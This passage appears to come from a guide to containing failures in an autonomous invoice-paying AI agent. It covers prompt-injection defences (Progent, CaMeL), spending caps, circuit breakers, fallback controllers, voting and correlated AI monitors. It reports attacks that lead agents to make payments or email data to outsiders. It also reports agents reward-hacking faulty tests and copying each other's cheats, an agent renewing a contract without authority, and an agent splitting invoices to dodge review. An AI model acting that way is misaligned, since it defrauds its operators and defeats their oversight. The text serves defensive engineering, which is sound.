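Neither deletion involved an attacker, as far as the accounts show. The invoice agent reads documents from strangers, which adds the risk of prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for that risk. Until developers can reliably detect injected instructions, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

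- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The invoice agent has all three. The company could remove the first by accepting invoices only from suppliers it has reason to trust, or the third by having the agent draft payments for a person to send. Otherwise, Meta's rule requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

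The rule addresses only the worst consequences of prompt injection. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples of a compliant design is a coding agent with access to live systems and no untrusted input. The PocketOS agent could have complied with the rule and still deleted the database.

### Progent: a rule for every call

If a person won't approve all 200 daily payments, something else has to check them. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) places a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the call's details, such as "allow payments to this supplier if the amount is at most $5,000". The checker decides without using a model, applying the "forbid" rules first and blocking any call that matches no rule.

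A model does write the policy, because a person couldn't write a new one for every task. It drafts the first version from the user's request alone. As the agent works, the model may propose changes. Once the agent has read the purchase order, for instance, the model might lower the limit from $5,000 to $1,500. A program for checking logical formulas then compares the policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

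A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy would allow anything the old one did not. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay $4,000 to another account, and the model follows it and proposes a rule allowing the payment. Comparing the new policy with the old one identifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion in that test to imitate a careless user. The guarantee against unapproved expansion therefore gave no protection, and the 1.0% depends on how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, which suggests that review need not take much time.

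Progent assumes that the user's request is honest and that every external effect passes through the checker. Users can add one version without changing the agent's code, but that version doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent. Progent also can't stop harm done through permitted calls. If the supplier file has the wrong account number, a rule that allows payments to the account on file will allow a payment to the wrong account.

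### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts, which would handle invoices like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request, "pay today's invoices", and descriptions of the tools. It never sees an invoice. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, extracts the supplier and amount, looks up the account and pays.
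2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, a second model reads the document and returns the value. This model has no tools.
3. The software records where each value came from, and keeps that record when the program combines values.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values' origins against the company's policies. One policy might be that account numbers must come from the supplier file.

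A hidden instruction to make a second payment has no effect because the program has already been written and doesn't include one. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

The text of an invoice can still influence the values the program uses. If the second model reads a $1,500 invoice total as $4,900, the program will pay $4,900 unless a policy compares the amount with the order. Text can also affect which branch of the program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a version of CaMeL adapted to agents that click through web pages. The plan included a step to deal with any cookie notice, so an attacker put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site while still following its plan. The adapted system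 kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended agents.

CaMeL also assumes that the request can be trusted. If the clerk pastes a supplier's email into the request, the planning model treats the email as an instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this gap along with manipulated output and indirect leaks of information.

The same thing can happen between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first fetched data about job applicants, with an attacker's instruction planted in it. The second summarised the data and sent the summary to the third in a message asking it to notify a colleague. The third treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy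 with a source of untrusted data has a path like this.

The proposed remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and hides the data channel from the receiving agent's planning model. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with separate channels.

### How both designs fare on newer tests

Later results for CaMeL are less favourable than the original 77%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing design, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent let 24 attacks through and completed 59 of the tasks. The comparison used adapted versions of both programs, which may explain part of the gap.

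AgentDojo also suits designs that plan in advance. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require such a change, for example because a website asks for a passcode that arrives by email. With four main models, undefended agents completed between 10% and 60% of these tasks, and agents using Progent completed between 3% and 25%. CaMeL completed none, because its program cannot take a step that the planning model didn't foresee. Progent did poorly because its policy model had to choose among about 33 tools per task on average. It made small mistakes about which ones to allow, and over a long task these blocked nearly everything useful.

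Li and colleagues deliberately chose slightly older models for that comparison, and the loss in performance is smaller with better ones. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A stronger model can plan for more branches in advance, but not for a step that nobody could predict.

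This matters less for paying invoices than for most office work, because routine invoices all need the same steps. The company could run those steps as a fixed program and send the exceptions, such as a letter about a new bank account, to a person.

### What a spending cap saves and what it delays

Neither design catches a wrong account number that is already in the supplier file, so the company also has to limit how much money can leave. In OpenAI's guide, the quantity to control is the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

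Suppose a faulty template puts the wrong account number into every payment, and nobody notices for four hours. At $37,500 an hour, the company loses $150,000. This assumes that the agent keeps to its usual amounts. If the fault also raises every payment to $5,000, the most the agent can send without review, the same 100 payments cost $500,000. With m as the largest payment allowed, r as the most payments per hour, T as the hours until someone stops the agent, and C as a cap on total spending over that time,

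worst-case loss = min(m × r × T, C)

Without a cap or a limit on the payment rate, the loss can reach the full account balance. A daily cap of $50,000 limits the loss to that amount in each of these cases, as long as someone notices before the cap resets the next day. The bank should enforce the cap so that it still applies if the harness fails.

The company normally pays $300,000 a day, however, so a low cap also stops most of its legitimate payments.

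| Daily cap | Four-hour fault, usual amounts | Four-hour fault, $5,000 each | Legitimate payments held back on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $500,000 | None |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | None |
| $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

With the $50,000 cap, the agent reaches its limit after 80 minutes and 33 invoices, and the other 167 wait. After five days the backlog is $1.25 million, which would take another 25 working days to clear even if no new invoices arrived.

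The company therefore needs a way to release more money during the day. For example, a reviewer could check ten payments from each $50,000 batch before allowing the next. Five releases would cover an average day. At three minutes a payment, the checks take two and a half hours of staff time. If the agent waits for them, the day's payments take ten and a half hours instead of eight. A fault that affects every payment should show up in the first check. If only three of the 33 payments in a batch are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one about two times in three, so a subtler fault could cost more than $50,000.

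A separate cap on payments to unconfirmed accounts causes much less delay. Suppose the bank keeps its own list of accounts the company has confirmed, and four payments a day, worth $6,000 in total, normally go to accounts that aren't on it. A $10,000 daily cap on such payments would rarely hold up a legitimate one. If the faulty template sends everything to an unlisted account, the bank stops the payments after six of average size, or $9,000. This cap doesn't limit duplicate payments or overpayments to confirmed suppliers, so the company would still want an overall cap. It could set the overall cap higher, because it knows who has the money and can ask for it back.

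A spending cap limits only how much money an agent can spend. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but the renewal is a new contract, and nobody authorized the agent to sign one. To prevent this, the company could allow payments only against an existing order and send everything else to a person.

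## Stopping a fault from spreading

A spending cap limits what a fault can cost, but not how many parts of the company it can reach. Suppose the company splits its work among four agents, each paying 50 of the 200 daily invoices. If all four fill in payments from the same faulty template, the company still misdirects $300,000 in a day.

Designers of flight computers stop faults from spreading by building fault containment regions, which are groups of parts that keep working whatever breaks outside them. Two regions must not share a power supply, memory, credentials or an update channel, because a fault in any of these could take down both. To find the weak points, an engineer lists everything two regions share and asks what would happen to both regions if any one item failed.

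Splitting a system this way leaves the average loss unchanged. If a single system misdirects a whole day's payments on 1% of days, it loses $3,000 a day on average. Four independent agents that each fail on 1% of days, losing $75,000 each time, also lose $3,000 a day on average. At least one of them fails on about 4% of days, but all four fail together on only one day in 100 million. The company therefore has losses more often, but they are usually small enough to survive, and ruinous ones are much rarer. But if the four agents share a supplier file that goes wrong on one day in 1,000, a total loss is about 100,000 times more likely than it would be from independent failures alone.

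### Cells, queues and staged releases

Software engineers often call a containment region a cell, which is a complete copy of the service that handles a fixed share of the customers. In the invoice company, each cell would have its own server, a bank key with its own limit, and a file covering only its suppliers. A thief who stole one key could reach only that cell's money.

Cells still depend on outside services such as the bank, and a slow service can cause trouble in every program waiting for it. Suppose the bank normally accepts 25 payments an hour and slows to ten. The queue then grows by 15 payments an hour. Without a limit, it holds 120 payments by the end of an eight-hour day. When the bank recovers, the harness sends them all at once, including any that staff have meanwhile paid by hand. If the queue is limited to 20 payments, it fills in 80 minutes and the harness refuses new requests,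 so staff learn about the problem that morning.

An update can also introduce a fault into every cell at once, so engineers release a new version to one cell before the others. The trial has to last long enough for an error to occur and for someone to notice it. If a new model gets 1% of invoices wrong, a cell that pays 50 invoices a day has about a 40% chance of making at least one error on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. But if suppliers take ten working days to complain, a five-day trial is too short unless a person checks the payments.

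### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 even though it had released its new trading software in stages. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the loss happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

From July 27, Knight copied the new code to its eight order-routing servers a few at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved Power Peg's counter, which signaled when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

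The stock exchange programme that needed the new code began on August 1, so the earlier stages had not tested the code on its live orders. When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a working count. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales. If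 the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have increased by about $2.5 million a second, and an automatic stop at the account's limit would have acted within the first second.

Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router that handled these orders.

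### The circuit breaker

In software, a circuit breaker is a program that stops calls to a service after too many failures. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his 2007 book *Release It!*. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists it among the controls for failures that cascade through networks of AI agents.

The breaker has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit, so "closed" means that everything is flowing normally. For the invoice agent's connection to the bank, the settings might be:

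| State | What the breaker does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Lets payments through and counts the bank's rejections in each batch of 20 | The third rejection in a batch opens the breaker |
| Open | Blocks all payments | After 15 minutes the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | Lets through one payment at a time | Three accepted payments in a row close the breaker, and any rejection reopens it for 30 minutes |

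The half-open state tests whether the problem is gone while risking only one payment at a time. Without it, the harness would have to restart at full speed and might repeat the original damage. The breaker should also run outside the agent's containment region, so that whatever disables the agent does not disable the breaker.

What the breaker counts matters as much as the threshold. Knight's unwanted orders were executing successfully, so a breaker that counted rejections could have stayed closed. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The invoice company could open the breaker if the agent's payments outnumber the invoices received. Neither counting rejections nor comparing totals would catch an agent that makes one payment per invoice but sends it to the wrong account, if the bank accepts the payment.

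### A simple controller in reserve

An open breaker leaves the company with no payments, which it can tolerate for an hour. An aircraft cannot do without a controller for even a few seconds. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture for systems like this. It has three parts:

- A capable controller that nobody has fully verified, such as one that uses machine learning.
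- A fallback controller that performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A monitor that watches the system's state and hands control to the fallback when danger is near.

The system stays safe whatever fault the capable controller has, provided that the monitor switches to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Engineers work out the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The monitor must switch before the capable controller could take the system outside that set, allowing for the time until the next check and the time the switch takes.

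For a car approaching an obstacle, where the fallback is to brake, the condition is

d ≥ v × T + v² / 2a

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, T the total delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 15 metres during the delay and 75 while braking. If the monitor switches to the fallback 90 metres from the obstacle, the car just stops in time. If it switches at 80 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h, even though the fallback works perfectly.

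The same condition applies to payments. Suppose the fallback is to withdraw suspect payments, which the bank permits until 4 p.m. If the monitor checks every 10 minutes and a withdrawal takes 20 minutes, the agent has to submit its last payment by 3:30. If it submits a bad payment after that, the monitor may detect it too late for anyone to withdraw it.

Simplex therefore makes the monitor and the fallback the trusted components. If the monitor's sensors miss the obstacle, it never switches.

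### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft uses the same structure, with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

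In 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a hard turn. The F-16 went into a steep dive, and its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

The developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose. A system that interrupted them often would ruin missions, and pilots would switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene, which requires accurate predictions of how the aircraft will respond. It also relies on a terrain map and the aircraft's estimate of its own position.

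It has the further advantage that one manoeuvre suits nearly every emergency it handles, because there is usually empty sky above the aircraft.

### When stopping is dangerous

Bloomfield and Rushby divide failures into safe and unsafe ones. A failed train that stops has failed safely, because railway signals keep other trains away. A car that stops in a fast lane has no such protection, and the traffic behind may hit it. Stopped driverless cars have also blocked emergency vehicles.

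A failing automated vehicle should reach a state that road engineers call its minimal risk condition. BSI, the British standards body, says in its definition, *Minimal risk condition*, that the form of this state depends on where the vehicle is and what has failed. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might stop gently on the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately. The vehicle has to recognise its surroundings to choose correctly, and the fault may have impaired that ability.

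Two recalls by the driverless taxi company Waymo in 2026 illustrate the conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, covers cars that might only slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road when they should have stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones because they had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

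On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo paused its freeway rides, changed its procedures and gradually brought the rides back from late July. On November 5, three cars entered another closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

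On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. The company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo also calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. That average covers many kinds of road and earlier versions of the software, so it is weak evidence about how the current software handles a closed freeway lane.

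Waymo stopped its freeway service in May, restarted it gradually, and had to stop again when the problem returned, much like a circuit breaker operated by people. The suspension also shows that a system can reach a safe state by stopping only part of its service. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week, and the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Taking the whole fleet's passenger service off freeways was much safer than having each car stop wherever it encountered the problem.

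Stopping the invoice agent does almost no harm at first, but the harm grows with the delay. After a day, the company may have to apologize to a supplier, and after two weeks the supplier may stop delivering. As a fallback, the company could run a simple program that pays only invoices that exactly match an order and go to a confirmed account, and leaves the rest for staff.

### Faults that travel in messages

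Separate servers and keys do not stop one agent from passing false information to another. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own container, files and credentials and could reach the others only through messages. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this, and no agent tried again. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the protocol itself checks agents' claims.

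Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it broke the first instruction to pass the faulty test.

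Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The automatic marking was part of the cause. Among single agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

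Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This does not prove that neighbours caused the difference, since some problems may have led agents across a whole network to cheat. Vaid's experiments that changed only what agents saw are stronger evidence of cause.

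Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones, but even a rejected cheat shows the next agent code that passes a test no honest solution can pass.

The results are limited because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't justify treating a model as immune.

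### What isolated agents should share

At the invoice company, one agent might split a $6,000 invoice into two $3,000 payments to avoid the review required above $5,000. If the payments go through and a shared record marks them "paid", the other three agents can learn the trick from that record, even if each agent has its own bank key.

The company can limit how many agents read each submission. If k agents read each one and each copies a cheat with probability q, one cheat leads to about k × q more. Using Vaid's 34% for q, six readers produce about two new cheats for each existing one, so cheating grows, while two readers produce about 0.7, so it dies out. This estimate is rough because the 34% comes from a different set-up and the calculation ignores agents that see several cheats at once.

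A stricter design lets cells exchange only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and a payment status, and has the harness check each field against its source. It would also keep rejected work out of the shared record, although Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work stops the spread. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. For example, a payment could stay "pending" until it passes a check for split invoices.

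Replacing an agent also seems to help. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The company could therefore start a new agent for each batch of invoices and pass on only a short set of notes.

Complete isolation would also block warnings, because they travel through the same channels as cheats. When honest agents in the large networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Timing mattered in smaller teams, where 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat after a warning, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. The company should therefore keep a separate channel for warnings and let a warning hold a payment before anyone marks the payment as approved.

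### The price of a false alarm

Any automatic stop will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. Suppose the bank rejects 1% of correct payments for harmless reasons, such as a supplier closing an old account. A breaker that opens at the third rejection in a batch of 20 will open falsely on about one working day in 100, while one that opens at the second will do so on about one working day in six.

The tighter setting stops a real fault sooner. Suppose a faulty template sends every payment to a wrong account and the bank's name check catches 30% of them. The third rejection comes after about ten payments on average, when seven have gone astray, a loss of $10,500. The second rejection comes after about seven payments, with a loss of about $7,000, so the tighter setting saves about $3,500 per fault.

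If each false stop costs $100 in staff time and delay, the extra false stops cost about $16 a day. The tighter setting is then worthwhile only if such a fault occurs more often than about once every 220 working days. For Knight, which lost an average of $10 million a minute while its router malfunctioned, even frequent false stops would have cost little by comparison. On a freeway, a false stop can injure someone, so a low threshold could cause more harm than it prevents.

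Staff who restart payments every week after false stops may start doing so without checking the rejected ones, or raise the threshold until the breaker never opens. The company can reduce this risk by making the early response milder. The harness could hold only payments to recently changed accounts at the second rejection, then stop all payments at the third until a person has reviewed the rejected ones.

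## Copies and checks that fail together

A circuit breaker reacts to errors after they have reached the bank, but redundancy can catch some of them earlier. Several copies of a component do the same work, and the system acts on the majority answer. For example, the invoice company could have three models read each invoice and pay only if at least two report the same account number and amount.

Suppose each model misreads 1% of invoices, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. At 200 invoices a day, wrong payments fall from two a day to about one every 17 working days. The true figure would be lower, because two wrong models may report different numbers, and the harness can hold a payment that has no majority. The company pays for three times as many model calls, and the benefit depends on the models'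 errors being independent.

### How many copies a vote needs

Suppose a system has n copies and must survive f faulty ones. A program called the voter collects the answers and works correctly. In the worst case, all f faulty copies give the same wrong answer, so the sound copies must outnumber them:

n − f > f, which means n ≥ 2f + 1

A system needs three copies to survive one faulty copy, and five to survive two. If copies can fail only by crashing, f + 1 copies are enough to survive f failures, because any answer that arrives is correct.

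The voter is a trusted component because a fault in it can override every copy, so engineers keep it simple. At the invoice company, the harness can act as the voter by comparing exact fields, such as account numbers and amounts. It could not easily compare free text, because two models rarely word the same answer the same way.

### Copies that have to agree among themselves

Some systems have no voter that every copy can rely on. Suppose the company runs copies of its payment software in several offices, and they must all act on the same instruction. A faulty copy can send "pay" to one office and "don't pay" to another.

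*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that a group exchanging ordinary unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f members that may lie in this way. The paper describes generals who must agree on a battle plan even though some of them are traitors, and engineers still call such faults Byzantine.

Three copies are too few to tolerate even one that sends false messages. Suppose copy A sends an order to copies B and C, which then compare what they received. B receives "pay" from A, but C reports that A's order was "don't pay". Either C's report is false or A sent two different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. If C is the faulty copy, B has to pay, because A is sound and ordered the payment. B must therefore always follow the order it received from A, and by the same reasoning so must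 C. If A is the faulty copy and sent two different orders, B pays and C doesn't, so two sound copies disagree.

A fourth copy, D, solves the problem if only one copy is faulty. B, C and D send each other the value they received from A, and each takes the majority of the three values it then holds. If D is faulty and sends a false value, B and C still each hold two correct ones. If A is faulty, B, C and D accurately repeat what they received, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. If there is no majority, they use an agreed default such as "don't pay".

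Lamport and colleagues extend the impossibility to larger groups by reducing the problem to the case of three generals. If nine generals could tolerate three traitors, then three generals could each simulate three of the nine and tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

If messages are signed, C can no longer invent an order from A, and two conflicting orders with A's signature expose A as the liar. The sound members can then agree despite any number of traitors, provided they can tell when a message is missing. On an ordinary network, a late message looks the same as one that nobody sent, so practical protocols usually still need 3f + 1 copies. A decision typically takes 2f + 1 votes. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, at least one of which is sound and will not vote for two conflicting decisions.

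Adding a small trusted memory to each copy reduces the number of copies needed. *Right to History* describes Attested Append-Only Memory, a design by Chun and colleagues in which each copy has a log that it can add to but not change. The log signs every entry along with its position, and the other copies ignore messages without that signature. A faulty copy can still send a wrong message, but it can't send different messages to different copies for the same position. Any two voting groups therefore need to share only one member, even if that member is faulty, so f + 1 votes out of 2f + 1 copies are enough. Surviving one fault takes three copies instead of four, for about 4% more overhead. However, the logs must be trusted, and an attacker who can forge their entries can make the copies disagree again.

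The invoice company can avoid the problem by sending every payment request through the harness, which passes an identical copy to each checker. An agent then cannot show different payments to different checkers.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

These thresholds specify how many faulty copies a system can survive, but not how likely several copies are to be faulty at once. If all three models misread a confusing letter in the same way, they will all vote for the same wrong reading.

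*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Designers of critical systems were using N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the results are put to a vote. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

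The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and every program was right on more than 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all 323 of the same tests. If those two programs had failed independently, they would have shared fewer than one failure on average.

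Some of the programmers made the same mistake in their reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. An angle of 0 or 180 degrees means they do, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. One explanation Knight and Leveson give is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They don't blame the specification, because an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities.

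Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment's conclusion was modest. The programs were short and solved a single problem, and the original paper says voting may still help, though perhaps less than the assumption of independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish whether programs fail independently in the most critical systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion uses. Nobody can run enough tests to find out whether the true rate is ten times higher.

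### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

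Programs written in different languages by different developers still failed together. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

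Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs outvote it. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, with at least two of its members wrong each time. Voting was therefore much better at removing errors unique to one program than errors that programs shared.

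Three models from different developers are therefore likely to give the invoice company some protection against random errors, but they give much less against a letter with two account numbers if the layout misleads all three.

### What a second check adds

The same problem affects checks. Let M₁ be the event that one check misses an error and M₂ the event that another check misses it. Wang and colleagues give the probability that both miss it:

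Pr(both miss) = Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁)

The share of errors that two checks both miss is the first check's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second check also misses. If each check misses 5% of errors independently, both miss 0.25%. But if the second check misses 60% of what the first one missed, both miss 3%. Out of 1,000 wrong payments, 30 get past both checks instead of two or three.

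A less accurate check can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the first check misses 5% of errors, and the second misses 20% of all errors, including 20% of those the first missed. Together they miss only 1%, although the second check alone is four times as likely to miss an error as the first.

To measure the overlap, the company has to test the second check on errors that the first one missed, because the second check's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it will do on those errors. If the company plants 1,000 errors and the first check misses 5%, it has 50 cases for the test.

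Wang and colleagues expect the errors of two checks to overlap heavily when both checks read the same inputs. A second model that reads the same invoice may well repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a clerk who phones the supplier has information that isn't on the invoice.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this idea on simulated supplier payments using twelve AI monitors, programs that approve or refuse a proposed payment. Each of four small models served as three of the monitors, and each monitor read the invoice email, the company's supplier record or the supplier's web portal. Simulated attackers tried to get fraudulent payments approved and correct ones refused.

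A false record can mislead every monitor that reads it, so four approvals based on one document may be no better evidence than one approval. Zanolini's rule therefore allows a payment only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources between them. On new test data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, a weighted vote, blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety, and a simple majority vote blocked 57.1%. Nearly all the test payments were under attack, so these rates don't predict what the company would see on an ordinary day.

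Vote counts among the twelve monitors explain much of the gap. If one source is false, the four monitors that read it may all approve a fraudulent payment, so a vote that counts every monitor equally must require at least five approvals to be safe. But some attacks made eight to ten monitors refuse a correct payment, which left only two to four approvals. That is too few for the equal vote, but the two-source rule still allows the payment if the remaining approvals come from monitors that read different sources.

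In one case the rule failed because the only two monitors that still reliably approved correct payments both read the invoice. A false invoice could have led both to approve a fraudulent payment, so no rule could tell a correct payment from a fraudulent one, much as B could not tell whether A or C was lying. Zanolini had predicted that some rule could handle every attack in the test, and this case refuted the prediction for the twelve models.

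He had also planned a test with a thirteenth monitor, a conventional program that compares the payment's fields with the supplier record. With this monitor included, a suitable rule existed for every attack measured. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

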